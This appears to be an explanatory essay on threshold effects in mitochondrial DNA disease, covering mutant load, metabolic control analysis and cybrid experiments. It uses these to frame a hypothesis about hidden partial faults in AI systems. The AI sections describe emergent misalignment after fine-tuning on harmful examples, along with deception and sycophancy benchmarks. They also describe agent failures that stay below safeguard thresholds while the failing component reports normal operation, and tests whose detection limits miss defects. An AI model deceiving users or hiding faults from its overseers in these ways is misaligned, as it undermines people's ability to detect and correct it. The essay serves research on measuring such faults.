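# Threshold effects in mixed mutant loads, and what they imply for measuring partial failures in AI systems

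## Mixed copies, thresholds and the question for AI testing

Mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA) is the small genome inside mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of a cell's energy. A cell holds hundreds to thousands of copies of it, and some can carry a harmful mutation while the rest are normal. The cell usually keeps working until the share of defective copies passes a threshold, which geneticists call the threshold effect. A fault in artificial intelligence (AI) may also affect only part of the training data, of a model or of a group of models. This raises the question of whether the faulty part could grow for a long time before an ordinary test reveals it.

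A family with the mutation m.8344A>G, which changes the DNA letter A at position 8344 to a G, shows the effect in people. Vincent, White and colleagues (2019) examined muscle samples from the family in *Quantitative 3D Mapping of the Human Skeletal Muscle Mitochondrial Network*. The elder sister, aged 22, had the mutation in 97% of the mtDNA copies in her muscle and had severe muscle disease. The younger sister, aged 20, had it in 40% of copies and had no symptoms. Their mother, aged 50, had it in 63% and had a mild form of the disease.

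The younger sister's muscle was still unusual. She had 2.6 times as many small mitochondria as healthy volunteers, and the most connected mitochondrial network and the most nanotunnels (thin tubes that join mitochondria) of anyone in the study. Vincent and colleagues interpreted this as compensation for mild stress. In her sister and mother, the network had largely broken up, and 79% and 71% of their mitochondria, respectively, had a simple, rounded shape, compared with 10% in the volunteers. The mother's mitochondria therefore looked nearly as bad as her elder daughter's, although her illness was much milder. Three people from one family, a generation apart in age, cannot establish a curve. But the younger sister is a clear example of someone who would pass a clinical examination despite changes that show up in a muscle sample.

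### What the copies do

Human mtDNA is a ring of 16,569 base pairs with 37 genes. Thirteen of the genes encode proteins. Another 22 encode transfer RNAs (tRNAs), which bring amino acids to the site where a protein is being built, and two encode ribosomal RNAs (rRNAs), which form part of the machinery that joins the amino acids together. Chinnery (2022) notes in *Precision mitochondrial medicine* that mitochondria contain over 1,100 kinds of protein. Genes in the cell nucleus encode nearly all of them. The thirteen that mtDNA encodes matter because they all belong to the respiratory chain.

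The respiratory chain is a set of protein complexes that converts energy from food into a form cells can use. Complexes I to IV pass electrons from digested food to oxygen, and the energy released pumps protons across the inner mitochondrial membrane. The protons flow back through complex V, which uses the flow to make ATP, the molecule that powers muscle contraction, nerve signals and most other work in the cell. A mutation in a protein gene directly damages one complex, but the family's mutation is in the tRNA gene for the amino acid lysine, so it can disrupt the production of many mitochondrial proteins at once.

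Cells that need more energy have more copies of mitochondrial DNA. *Clinical Validation of Digital PCR for Precise m.3243A>G Heteroplasmy Quantification* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 10 copies per mitochondrion and 100 to 10,000 per cell. Chinnery gives a higher upper figure of tens of thousands in a muscle fibre, which is a single very long cell. Every copy carries the same genes, so normal copies can supply the RNA and protein that mutant copies fail to supply, and the cell can do without many of its normal copies.

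### How a mixture arises and drifts

Heteroplasmy is the presence of more than one version of mtDNA in the same cell or tissue. The mutant load is the percentage of copies that carry a given harmful mutation. A new mutation starts in one molecule, so its load is tiny at first. It can then rise by chance, because cells copy and break down mtDNA throughout life. *Clonal Mosaicism of Mitochondrial DNA Heteroplasmy as a Molecular Clock of Aging* (2026) points out that this happens even in cells that no longer divide. When a cell does divide, its two daughter cells may receive different mixtures.

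The largest jumps in mutant load occur between generations. Children inherit their mtDNA from their mother, and early in the formation of her eggs the number of copies per cell falls sharply, to about 200 in mice and 500 in humans by Chinnery's figures. Geneticists call this the bottleneck. A small sample can differ a lot from the population it came from, so eggs from one woman can have very different loads.

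Pallotti, Binelli and colleagues (2014), in *A Wide Range of 3243A>G/tRNALeu(UUR) (MELAS) Mutation Loads*, measured mutation loads in two Italian families with m.3243A>G. This mutation can cause MELAS, a disease with stroke-like episodes. Four eggs from one unaffected woman had loads between 10% and 67%. Another unaffected woman had one child with a load of 81%, who developed MELAS, while her other children had none of the mutation in any tissue tested.

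Chance alone can produce differences of this size. Suppose that the load starts at p, and that each of g cell divisions passes on a random sample of N units of mtDNA. The standard formula for random drift gives the variance of the load among the eggs:

variance = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/N)^g]

Pallotti and colleagues assumed 24 divisions and worked back from the observed spread to N, which came out at 89 for the first woman. With p at 42%, the average of her four eggs, the formula then gives a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Four eggs are very few, and the one study of the same mutation with a large sample, 82 eggs, had put N at 173. Even that value leaves a standard deviation of about 18 points. (N is smaller than the count of molecules, perhaps because several copies travel together as one unit, but the mechanism is still in dispute.)

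Loads also differ between tissues in the same person. Burr and Chinnery (2024) explain in *Origins of tissue and cell-type specificity in mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA) disease* that the load of m.3243A>G falls with age in blood but not in muscle. A blood test can therefore come back negative in someone whose muscles carry a high load.

### Two thresholds, and a third usage

"Threshold" has several meanings in this literature, and Burr and Chinnery distinguish two. The biochemical threshold is the mutant load above which a respiratory chain defect can be measured in a single cell. The clinical threshold is the mutant load in a whole tissue above which symptoms appear.

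The difference is visible in muscle when pathologists stain a thin slice for complex IV, which depends on mtDNA. In a patient, the slice often looks like a mosaic, in which some fibres stain normally and others, with loads above the biochemical threshold, do not. The muscle's weakness depends on the proportion of deficient fibres, so the average load can be misleading. For example, if an imaginary mutation has a biochemical threshold of 80% and every fibre has a load of 60%, no fibre is deficient. If half the fibres have a load of 95% and half have 25%, the average is still 60%, but half the fibres are deficient.

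Rossignol and colleagues (2003), in *Mitochondrial threshold effects*, use "biochemical threshold" for a later causal step, the loss of activity in one complex that respiration as a whole can tolerate before it falls. A cell can be past the threshold in Burr and Chinnery's sense, with a measurable loss in complex IV, and still consume oxygen at a normal rate. Rossignol and colleagues also describe a translational threshold, at the earlier step where mitochondria build proteins from genetic instructions. Each step can have its own spare capacity, the amount by which a component can weaken before the whole system's output falls noticeably. Mathematical models provide more than one explanation for that capacity. From here on, "biochemical threshold" has Burr and Chinnery's meaning unless a source defines it otherwise.

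Most readers will see a figure of 60 to 90%, which two 2025 reviews, *Implications of mtDNA in human health and diseases* and *Mitochondrial Diseases*, give as the load at which disease appears. Chinnery gives a looser figure for the biochemical threshold, typically above 50%, and above 75% for several mutations. Similar numbers are therefore used for two different quantities, the load that causes a defect in a cell and the load that causes symptoms in a person. For now, the range is best treated as a conventional figure, especially since Fetterman and co-authors, in a 2024 systematic review, question whether a biochemical threshold of over 60% holds across mutations and cell types.

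One exception is the mutation m.5545C>T, which damages tissue at loads below 25%, according to *Implications of mtDNA in human health and diseases*. At the other extreme, some carriers of mutations for Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a cause of sudden loss of sight, have the mutation in every copy and never fall ill. By Chinnery's figures, about 40% of the men and 10% of the women who carry one develop symptoms. For some mutations, the effect seems to depend on the absolute number of normal copies rather than the percentage of mutant ones. At a load of 80%, a cell with 1,000 copies has 200 normal ones, and a cell with 5,000 has 1,000. Mancio-Cárdenas, García-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitochondrial Genomic Variation in Rare and Metabolic Diseases*, conclude that no single threshold predicts dysfunction for all variants and tissues.

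### Language models and two ways to examine them

A language model is a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It writes whole answers by repeating this step. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with example texts and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the examples.

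Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general model on customer-service conversations. Safety researchers sometimes fine-tune a model on harmful answers to find out what else changes. The percentage of harmful or wrong examples in the set is the contamination share, which many papers call the dose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares versions of a model fine-tuned on sets in which 0%, 75% or 100% of the answers were harmful.

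In such experiments, training a model on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make its behaviour broadly harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) excludes two cases from this definition. A model that is trained on bad medical advice and gives more of it does not count, because it has only learned what it was taught. Nor does a model that gives bad answers because fine-tuning has made it less capable.

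The same paper uses a behavioural test to look for the spread. This kind of test assesses a model only by its answers or actions, much like asking a patient to climb the stairs. The paper's benchmark, EMERGE, covers eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

An internal reading is closer to a muscle biopsy. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers at each layer, which researchers can record and search for patterns. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), for example, traces the harmful behaviour to a limited set of directions within those numbers. These directions are linked to the character in which the model answers, and they were present before the fine-tuning. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading that text falls between the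 two methods, because it can reveal something the answer leaves out, but it is still the model's output and a person or another model has to judge what it means.

### What could stand in for a defective copy

In AI research, a bad training example, a damaged part of one model, or a faulty agent in a group could each be the counterpart of a mutant mtDNA molecule, though none is an exact match.

Bad training examples have the most convenient measure, since their share of the training data is a percentage, like mutant load. But a training example is an input, not a working copy inside the model. After fine-tuning, only the examples' combined effect on one set of weights remains, and the model uses those weights for every answer. A model trained on 75% harmful examples does not contain three bad copies of something for each good one, so it has no good copies that could compensate for bad ones.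 If a threshold appears in such experiments, it needs a different explanation from the one that holds for cells.

A damaged component is at least part of the running model. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), researchers imitated aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, by disabling the 2% of components that contributed most to the symptoms in question. Copies of mtDNA carry the same genes, so it makes little difference which ones are mutant. The components of a model do different jobs, so disabling the most important 2% is not equivalent to disabling a random 2%.

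Of the AI cases, the faulty agent is most like a mutant copy in form. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks, often by running software, and several agents may work on one job. If they are interchangeable, sound agents can make up for a bad one, as normal mtDNA makes up for mutant copies. But agents also pass work to each other, so one agent's error can spread to others. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures that build up over many steps, each deviation too small to set off any safeguard, while the failing component reports that it is working normally. Its formula for the visible error simply adds up these deviations. The damage therefore grows from the first step, and the threshold is the amount of error needed to set off a safeguard.

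### The question in testable form

The comparison between mutant load and faults in AI is an inference from two separate literatures. No source appears to draw it directly, although several come near:

- Zlokapa and Tan (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, prove that a suitably built network can compute reliably if the faultiness of each neuron stays below a sharp threshold. Here every neuron is somewhat unreliable, whereas in a cell some copies are defective and others are sound.
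- *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) treats the removal of a component from an AI system as a mutation. Of 568 major removals, 68% did harm, 19% made no clear difference and 13% helped. The comparison concerns the effects of separate changes, so there is no mixture whose share could rise.
- *Model Medicine* (2026) borrows the language of diagnosis and reports a tipping point in agents whose supply of energy in a simulation ran down. Their decisions got worse in proportion to the shortage before the abrupt change, so the trouble was visible early.
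- Das (2025), in *Neural Genomics of AI Foundation Models*, likens a model's behaviour to an organism's traits and its internal structure to the genes behind them, without anything like a mutant load.

The hypothesis is that as the share of defects rises from zero, a defect grows steadily inside the system, while the tested behaviour stays flat until the share reaches some threshold. Testing this requires measuring both the internals and the behaviour of the same system at several shares. The hypothesis fails if behaviour worsens in proportion to the share from the start. It also fails if the internals don't change until the behaviour does, because then there was no hidden defect to find.

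A flat stretch in the results has two possible causes. The system may have spare capacity, as a cell with a moderate mutant load does, so its behaviour is unchanged. Or its behaviour may already be slightly worse, but by less than the test's detection limit, the smallest effect it would reliably find. That limit is easy to underestimate. If a model gives a harmful answer to one question in 200 on average, a test of 350 questions will find no harmful answers about one time in six.

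## Mathematical models of how spare capacity hides a defect

Metabolic control analysis provides a formula for how far a pathway's output falls when one of its enzymes weakens. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up one chemical reaction, and in a pathway each enzyme's product is the next one's raw material. The theory grew out of *The Control of Flux* (Kacser and Burns, 1973) and independent work by Heinrich and Rapoport. The formula explains how a system can have spare capacity that nobody designed and that evolution did not have to select for.

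### One weak step in a chain

Kacser and Burns asked how a pathway's steady rate, or flux, changes when one enzyme changes by a small amount and the others stay the same. The flux control coefficient, C, is the percentage change in flux divided by the percentage change in the enzyme. If a 1% cut in the enzyme lowers the flux by 0.1%, C is 0.1. If the flux falls by 1%, C is 1 and the enzyme is a true bottleneck.

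The coefficients of all the enzymes in a pathway add up to 1. If every enzyme increases by 1% at once, every reaction runs 1% faster, the concentrations of the intermediates stay the same, and the flux rises by exactly 1%. For small changes, that 1% is the sum of the enzymes' separate contributions. In an unbranched pathway of ten enzymes, the average coefficient is therefore 0.1, and at most one enzyme can have a coefficient close to 1. Most of the others will look as if the cell has more of them than it needs.

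C describes small changes, whereas a mitochondrial disease can remove most of an enzyme's activity. In the simplest case, algebra gives the effect of large losses too. Assume that the enzymes are far from saturated, meaning that each could work faster if it had more material. The rate of each reaction then depends in a straight line on the concentrations before and after it, and the chain behaves like electrical resistors in series:

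flux = F / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

F is the driving force, which depends on the concentrations at the two ends of the chain. Each r is the resistance of one step, and it is inversely proportional to the amount of enzyme. An enzyme's C is its share of the total resistance. Take the original total as 1. If the enzyme keeps only a fraction e of its activity, its resistance grows from C to C/e, while the rest of the chain still contributes 1 − C, so the new total is 1 − C + C/e. Dividing the new flux by the old one gives

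relative output = 1 / (1 − C + C/e)

When C is 0.1, output is 91% of normal at half the enzyme's normal activity, 71% at a fifth and 34% at a twentieth. When C is 0.4, output is 71%, 38% and 12% of normal at the same activity levels.

This curve bends smoothly, with no abrupt change at any value of e, and output starts to fall slowly with the first loss of enzyme activity. The position of the "threshold" therefore depends on how large a fall one counts. With C at 0.1, output is down by 5% when the enzyme has lost 34% of its activity, by 10% when it has lost 53%, and by half when it has lost 91%. A test with a detection limit of 10% would find nothing wrong until more than half the enzyme's activity had gone. In this model, spare capacity and an insensitive test both contribute to a flat stretch in the results, because a low C makes the fall slow and the detection limit determines how large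 a fall the test can miss.

The pathway's internal state changes faster than its output. Material builds up in front of a weak step, so that step takes a growing share of the driving force:

share = C / (C + e(1 − C))

With C at 0.1, halving the enzyme's activity raises the share from 10% to 18% but reduces output by only 9%. At a fifth of normal activity, the share is 36%. (The same expression gives the enzyme's new control coefficient, so a minor step becomes a bottleneck as it weakens.) Measuring the concentrations on either side of the step would give a much larger signal than measuring the output.

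There is fairly good evidence that most coefficients are small. An early experiment by R. Tateson in Kacser's laboratory resembles heteroplasmy, because the bread mould *Neurospora* can hold two kinds of nuclei in the same filaments. Tateson varied the proportion of normal nuclei to nuclei with an inactive gene for one of three enzymes in the pathway that makes arginine. All three enzymes had small coefficients at their normal levels. Tateson took few measurements at very low levels, but the curves have to reach zero, because the mould makes no arginine if any of the three enzymes is missing.

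By 1995, when Kacser and Fell commented on a reprint of the paper, experiments that directly varied enzyme levels had given coefficients between 0 and 0.8, mostly at the low end. Tyrosinase, an enzyme that mice use to make the pigment melanin, is an exception in the original paper, with a coefficient at normal levels that was "not very small". Kacser and Burns also pointed to inherited diseases of metabolism, most of which are recessive. A carrier with one faulty gene has about half the normal enzyme activity but almost no change in flux.

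### Why tissues have different thresholds

Researchers can imitate a mitochondrial defect of any size with a poison. Cyanide blocks complex IV, so they add it in small steps. At each step they measure the activity of complex IV on its own and respiration as a whole, and they plot one against the other. *The kinetic basis of threshold effects observed in mitochondrial diseases* (Letellier, Heinrich and colleagues, 1994) found a threshold in respiration like the one in patients. The experiment involved no mutation, so the kinetics of the respiratory chain are enough to produce the effect. *Respirasome Persistence Without Efficient Electron Channeling in Cardiac Mitochondria* (2026) applies the same method to heart mitochondria from animals with high blood pressure.

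The position of the threshold varies with the control coefficient (C) of the blocked step, according to Mazat's *Metabolic control analysis and threshold effect in oxidative phosphorylation*, which compares coefficients in liver, kidney, brain, skeletal muscle and heart. A mutation can be present in every tissue of a patient and still make only some of them ill. The usual explanation is that the tissues have different mutant loads, but Rossignol, Malgat and colleagues (1999) argued in *Threshold effect and tissue specificity* that this cannot be the only reason. The formula gives another reason, which is that tissues can differ in C. If two tissues have both lost 80% of the same complex, one with a C of 0.1 still respires at 71% of its normal rate and one with a C of 0.4 at 38%.

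Coenzyme Q, the small molecule that carries electrons to complex III, shows how widely tissues can differ. According to the review *Understanding coenzyme Q* (2024), mouse kidney mitochondria respire fully with less than half the normal amount, while heart mitochondria with about 35% of it have only about half their capacity. If we assume, roughly, that the formula applies to a carrier as it does to an enzyme, the heart figure implies a C of about 0.54. The kidney figure implies a C below about 0.05, provided the measurements could detect a 5% fall. Liver cells are even more tolerant, and losing almost all their coenzyme Q does them only mild or moderate harm. The reasons for these differences are poorly understood, according to the review, so C summarizes them well but does not yet explain them.

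### Where the simple formula fails

The calculation so far weakens only one step, but many mtDNA mutations weaken several. Those in tRNA genes, such as m.3243A>G and m.8344A>G, can affect complexes I, III, IV and V together. Under the summation rule, if several steps fall to the same fraction e of normal activity, their coefficients add. Four steps with a C of 0.1 each therefore behave like one step with a C of 0.4. When all four fall to a fifth of normal activity, output is 38%, compared with 71% when only one does. If every step in the chain weakened equally, the combined C would be 1 and there would be no spare capacity. Experiments that poison a single complex may therefore overestimate how well a cell tolerates a tRNA mutation. In a real cell the complexes would not weaken equally, and those that depend only on nuclear genes might not weaken at all, so the true figure should be somewhere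 in between.

Saturation can put a sharp corner in the curve. Suppose that material enters a pathway at a fixed rate and that a later enzyme could handle four times as much. That enzyme can lose three quarters of its activity without changing steady output, but beyond that point output falls in direct proportion to the activity that remains. This corner, where C changes from 0 to 1, is closer to what people usually mean by a threshold. A majority vote or a scoring rule with a pass mark can also turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. Other departures from the simple kinetics can remove the protection that spare capacity gives. *Nonlinear Enzyme Kinetics Can Lead to High Metabolic Flux Control Coefficients* (1996) makes this objection to the idea that changing any one enzyme has little effect on a pathway.

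It is also risky to measure C in a healthy system and assume that it stays constant. de Atauri, Foguet and Cascante (2023), in *Control analysis in the identification of key enzymes driving metabolic adaptations*, warn that control coefficients are accurate only for small changes, because large ones redistribute control among the enzymes. In the simple chain, if C stayed at 0.1, reducing an enzyme to a twentieth of its normal activity would leave output at 74% of normal. The formula, which allows for redistribution, gives 34%.

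De Atauri and colleagues also took a model of the first part of sugar breakdown in mouse muscle and changed which substance inhibits the first enzyme. They gave each version the same flux and concentrations, but control was still distributed differently. Two systems can thus perform identically when healthy and respond differently to the same damage, so normal output does not show how much spare capacity a system has.

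Some measurements in the respiratory chain seem to conflict with the summation rule. A laboratory that studied beef heart mitochondria found coefficients close to 1 for both complex I and complex III, which is impossible for two separate steps in a simple chain. *Molecular and Supramolecular Structure of the Mitochondrial Oxidative Phosphorylation System* (2021), a review from the same laboratory, repeats its explanation that the two complexes are physically joined and act as one enzyme. If so, damage to either would lower respiration almost in proportion. Blaza and colleagues objected that the poison for complex I competes with coenzyme Q, which distorts the measurement, and they obtained an impossible value above 1 when they used a similar method. The laboratory replies that it used a different substitute for coenzyme Q that competes less. Since the review comes from one side of the dispute,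 complexes I and III are a poor basis for a general figure for spare capacity.

Studies with inhibitors had suggested that complex III must lose more than 40–80% of its activity before respiration falls much. The mice in *A Mild Impairment of Mitochondrial Electron Transport Has Sex-Specific Effects on Lifespan* (2011) had a mutation that removed only 15–21%. With C at 0.1, that should reduce output by 2 or 3%, which would be hard to detect. Respiration was indeed unchanged when the mitochondria used glutamate and malate as fuel, but it fell in liver mitochondria that used succinate, and young males had a lower metabolic rate. The paper's tentative explanation is that electrons flow faster with succinate, which puts more demand on complex III. If so, the formula still holds, but C varies with how hard the system is working, even within one tissue, and a test under light demand can miss a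 defect that heavier demand would expose.

### One stage after another

A mutation can cause symptoms through several stages. The mutant load affects how much working protein the cell makes, the amount of protein affects the activity of a complex, that activity affects respiration, and poor respiration can cause symptoms. Each stage can absorb part of the loss. *Tissue-specific differences in the assembly of mitochondrial Complex I* (2023) reports an example in mice with a mutation in *ECSIT*, a gene involved in assembling complex I. Complex I proteins were about 30% lower in the brain, with no visible change in the activity of the complex. They were about 60% lower in the liver, with only a small loss of activity. The heart had lost more protein, and its complex I activity was clearly lower.

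If every stage follows the formula for a simple chain, the output of one stage becomes the e of the next, and two stages with coefficients C and D act like a single stage with coefficient C × D. Three stages with a coefficient of 0.4 each, none of them very protective alone, act like one stage with a coefficient of 0.064.

The table shows how a defect passes through three such stages. It assumes that mutant copies contribute nothing, so a load of 80% leaves 20% of the normal supply. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

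| Mutant load | Working protein | Activity of the complex | Respiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 86% | 94% |
| 80% | 38% | 61% | 80% |
| 95% | 12% | 25% | 45% |

At a load of 80%, a researcher measuring protein would see a severe defect, while one measuring respiration would see a mild one. The two researchers would also report different thresholds for the same mutation.

There is less reason to extend the multiplication to symptoms. The formula describes material flowing through a chain, but symptoms such as seizures or a weak leg are not flows, and they also depend on how many cells have failed and which ones.

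### A model in which the cell adapts

Metabolic control analysis, as used here, changes only the damaged step in the cell's machinery. *Mitochondrial DNA density homeostasis accounts for a threshold effect* (Aryaman, Johnston and Jones, 2017) instead attributes the threshold mainly to the cell's own response. In its model, a cell with a rising mutant load first shrinks. Shrinking lowers the cell's energy needs and maintains its density of normal mtDNA (normal copies per unit of volume). At a load of 30%, for instance, a cell would have to shrink to 70% of its original volume to hold that density steady.

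Aryaman and colleagues propose that the cell shrinks to its minimum volume near a critical load, h*, and then switches from reducing energy demand to raising energy supply. It breaks down less of the messenger RNA (the working copies of genes) for the respiratory chain. It also increases glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar outside the mitochondria, which yields some ATP without oxygen. With more energy available, the cell partly regains its volume.

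The central equations are short. With h as the mutant load, N as the total number of mtDNA copies and each k as a constant:

- normal mtDNA = N(1 − h)
- protein = normal mtDNA × messenger RNA / rate of protein breakdown
- cell volume = k₁ × protein + k₂ × glycolysis
- growth rate = k₃ / cell volume
- maximum respiration = k₄ × protein

The model treats N as constant. Glycolysis stays level up to h* and then rises linearly. The amount of messenger RNA is proportional to normal mtDNA, so at low loads protein falls with the square of the normal share. At a load of 20%, protein would fall to 64% of its normal level, so this step amplifies the defect instead of buffering it. Maximum respiration is linear in protein, so there is no spare capacity there either. The cell is protected by its adjustment, which also affects its size and growth. Cells with loads between 20% and 90% should be smaller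 than normal cells and multiply faster, so someone who judged them by their growth would rate them healthier than normal.

Picard and colleagues (2014) collected the data from cybrids, cells made by moving a patient's mtDNA into cells that have none of their own. The recipients were bone cancer cells, and their loads of m.3243A>G ranged from 0 to 100%. Several measurements rose and fell more than once as the load increased, which a chain of passive stages would not produce. For example, messenger RNA for the respiratory chain peaked at a load of 60%, and glycolysis RNA peaked at 90%.

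Aryaman and colleagues acknowledge limits to what their data can support. The experiment had one biological replicate, so the error bars show measurement precision, not variation between repeated experiments. They designed the model's structure while looking at the same data and did not formally compare it with alternatives. The model has 12 adjustable parameters for seven measured features, though seven straight lines would need 14. Cybrids often have unstable chromosomes, and making them can itself alter metabolism.

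The estimate of h* is also imprecise. Given the model and the data, h* has a 50% probability of lying between 34% and 44%, but the 90% interval runs from 27% to 89%. h* is the load at which the cell's response changes, not the biochemical threshold.

The model fails at a mutant load of 100%. As the load rises from 90% to 100%, glycolysis RNA drops by 57%, yet the cells maintain their volume and keep growing with only about 30% of the normal amount of respiratory chain protein. Aryaman and colleagues could not identify the cells' energy source and left these data out of the fit.

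The assumption that mutant copies contribute nothing is also weak. It requires tRNAs to stay near the mtDNA that encodes them, so that normal copies cannot help their neighbours much. But when Ono and colleagues fused cells that had a mutation in one tRNA gene with cells that had a mutation in another, the hybrids regained respiration, presumably by sharing the healthy tRNAs. The recovery took ten days, long enough for some slower adaptation to explain it, so the result is evidence against the assumption but does not disprove it.

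The evidence for mitochondrial density is stronger because it comes from several kinds of cell. In HeLa cells, a human cancer line, mitochondria occupy a steady 10–11% of the cytoplasm's area throughout the cell cycle, and budding yeast keeps its mitochondrial content in proportion to bud size. These observations make it plausible that cells regulate density, but they do not show that a failure of this regulation causes the threshold effect.

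### What an average conceals

Both models describe one cell, or an average cell. In a tissue, the number of failed cells also depends on how widely their loads vary around the average. Suppose for illustration that a cell fails when its load exceeds 80%, and that loads in a tissue follow a normal distribution with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The failure point is 1.33 standard deviations above the average, so about 9% of the cells have failed. With the same average and a standard deviation of 5 points, about 3 cells in 100,000 would have failed.

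Averaging also makes an abrupt threshold look gradual. Every cell in this example fails abruptly, but as the tissue's average load rises from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80%, with the spread kept at 15 points, the share of failed cells rises from 2% to 9%, 25% and 50%. A researcher with only tissue averages would draw a smooth curve and could wrongly conclude that individual cells decline gradually.

Even when cells do not fail abruptly, a tissue with unevenly distributed mutant copies has a lower output than its average load suggests. Under the smooth formula, with C at 0.1 and e as the share of normal copies, a tissue in which every cell has a load of 60% has an output of 87%. If half the cells are at 95% and half at 25%, as in the earlier muscle example, the average load is still 60% but the output is only 66%. The cells with low loads are already near their maximum output and cannot make up for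 the others.

### Results that would count against the models

The formula for the simple chain is easy to test, because one measurement near full activity fixes the whole curve. If a step has a C of 0.1, respiration should be at 71% when a fifth of the step's activity is left. A reading above 90% at that point, followed by a collapse, would rule out the simple chain for that step and suggest something like the saturated enzyme. The formula also predicts that, at the same loss of complex IV, a cell with a tRNA mutation should respire less than one in which only complex IV is damaged. Equal respiration would mean that the coefficients of the other complexes are close to zero or that the cell compensates in a way the formula omits.

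Testing the density model requires measuring volume and normal mtDNA in the same single cell, as Aryaman and colleagues recommend. The number of normal copies per unit of volume should hold steady up to the critical load and then fall. If it fell in proportion to the load from the start, the central claim would be wrong. The model also implies that cells with more total mtDNA should reach the switch at a higher load.

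Determining the shape of the threshold also requires measurements of single cells. If cells fail abruptly at a mutant load of 80%, nearly all cells at 75% should work normally and nearly all cells at 85% should be deficient. If each cell's function instead declines along a smooth curve as the load rises, the two groups should differ only slightly.

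## Experiments on cells with a known mutant load

To plot a cell's function against its mutant load, researchers need cells that differ in load and in as little else as possible. Cells from different patients are a poor choice because patients also differ in their nuclear genes. Many laboratories therefore use cybrids (short for cytoplasmic hybrids), whose nuclei all come from the same standard cell line.

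### Making a cybrid

A laboratory first grows human cells, often the bone cancer line 143B, with a drug that blocks the copying of mtDNA. After enough divisions the cells have no mtDNA left. They can no longer respire, but they survive on glycolysis if the culture medium supplies substances such as uridine, which they cannot make without a respiratory chain.

The researchers then fuse the recipient cells with patient cells whose nuclei they have removed, or with the patient's platelets, which have no nucleus. Each hybrid has the recipient's nucleus and the patient's mitochondria. They grow a colony from each hybrid and measure its mutant load. If colonies with different loads respire differently, inherited differences between their nuclei are unlikely to be the reason.

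In an early experiment, Chomyn and colleagues (1991) showed that a defect can be transferred with the mitochondria. Their paper, *In Vitro Genetic Transfer of Protein Synthesis and Respiration Defects*, describes moving mitochondria from a patient's muscle precursor cells, where they made proteins poorly, into two genetically unrelated human cell lines that had no mtDNA. Both lines then showed the same defect, along with low respiration and low complex IV activity, so the defect did not depend on the patient's nuclear genes.

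### The classic thresholds

A year later, Chomyn and colleagues (1992), in *MELAS Mutation in mtDNA Binding Site for Transcription Termination Factor*, made cybrids with mitochondria from three unrelated patients with m.3243A>G. Cybrids with almost no normal mtDNA made few mitochondrial proteins and respired poorly. Normal copies strongly protected the cells once they exceeded 6% of the total, which puts the threshold near 94% mutant mtDNA. Aryaman and colleagues cite the same experiment for a threshold of about 90% for oxygen consumption. They also cite a threshold of about 60% for respiratory enzyme activity in fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells, usually from skin) with this mutation.

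A threshold above 90% implies a lot of spare capacity. Suppose that mutant copies contribute nothing and that the formula for a simple chain holds all the way from DNA to respiration. To keep respiration at 90% of normal with only 6% of the normal copies, the combined control coefficient would have to be about 0.007. This is possible, since three successive stages with a coefficient of 0.19 each would be enough. Alternatively, the few normal copies may supply tRNA to the whole mitochondrion, where it also helps translate the intact protein genes on mutant copies.

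Boulet and colleagues (1992), in *Distribution and threshold expression of the tRNA(Lys) mutation in skeletal muscle*, favour this second explanation for m.8344A>G. They used muscle precursor cells, which naturally fuse into long fibres, instead of cybrids. They grew colonies of these cells from patients with MERRF, a disease that causes epilepsy and muscle weakness, and most colonies had only mutant mtDNA. By fusing mutant and normal cells in different proportions, they could set the mutant load of the resulting fibres. About 15% normal mtDNA restored protein production and complex IV activity to near normal, which puts the threshold at roughly 85% mutant mtDNA.

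The loss was greater for parts of complexes I and IV than for parts of complex V, and it correlated roughly with a protein's size and the number of lysines in it. This makes sense because the mutation affects the tRNA that delivers lysine. If, for illustration, the shortage of this tRNA gave each lysine a 5% chance of stopping production, 77% of attempts to make a protein with five lysines would succeed, but only 36% of attempts to make one with twenty.

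Large deletions have a lower threshold. In 1991 Hayashi and colleagues moved mtDNA with a large deletion into HeLa cells that had no mtDNA, and found that protein production and complex IV activity fell once more than about 60% of the mtDNA carried the deletion. Smith, Whitehall and Greaves (2022), in *Mitochondrial DNA mutations in ageing and cancer*, still give about 60% as typical for large deletions, against 80–90% for m.3243A>G and m.8344A>G. One likely reason is that a large deletion removes protein genes as well as tRNA genes. A mitochondrion can use tRNAs from other mitochondria to read the protein genes it still has, but those tRNAs can't make up for the protein genes it has lost.

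### Two Pearson syndrome lines

Pearson syndrome is a rare disease that begins in infancy, usually with severe anaemia, and results from a single large deletion in mtDNA. In *Development and characterization of cell models harbouring mtDNA deletions*, Hernández-Ainsa, López-Gallardo and colleagues (2022) made cybrids from two boys with the disease. The first boy's deletion removes about 5,000 of the 16,569 base pairs in mtDNA, and the second's removes 6,514. For each boy, they compared cybrids at three mutant loads with a cybrid that had his mtDNA without the deletion.

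| Measurement | First boy's cybrids (45%, 60%, 90%) | Second boy's cybrids (60%, 70%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and activity of complex IV | Normal at 45%, reduced from 60% | Reduced from 60% |
| Oxygen consumption | Normal at 45% and 60%, reduced at 90% | Normal at 60%, reduced from 70% |
| ATP from mitochondria | Normal at 45% and 60%, reduced at 90% | Normal at 60%, reduced from 70% |
| Voltage across the inner membrane | Reduced at 45% only | About 20% lower at all three loads |
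| Internal structure of mitochondria | Abnormal at all three loads | Abnormal at all three loads |

At 60% mutant load, both lines had a measurable defect in complex IV but respired normally. The hypothesis about AI systems requires this pattern. The buffering seems to occur in stages, because the amount of complex IV fell more than its activity, and at 60% its activity fell while oxygen consumption did not.

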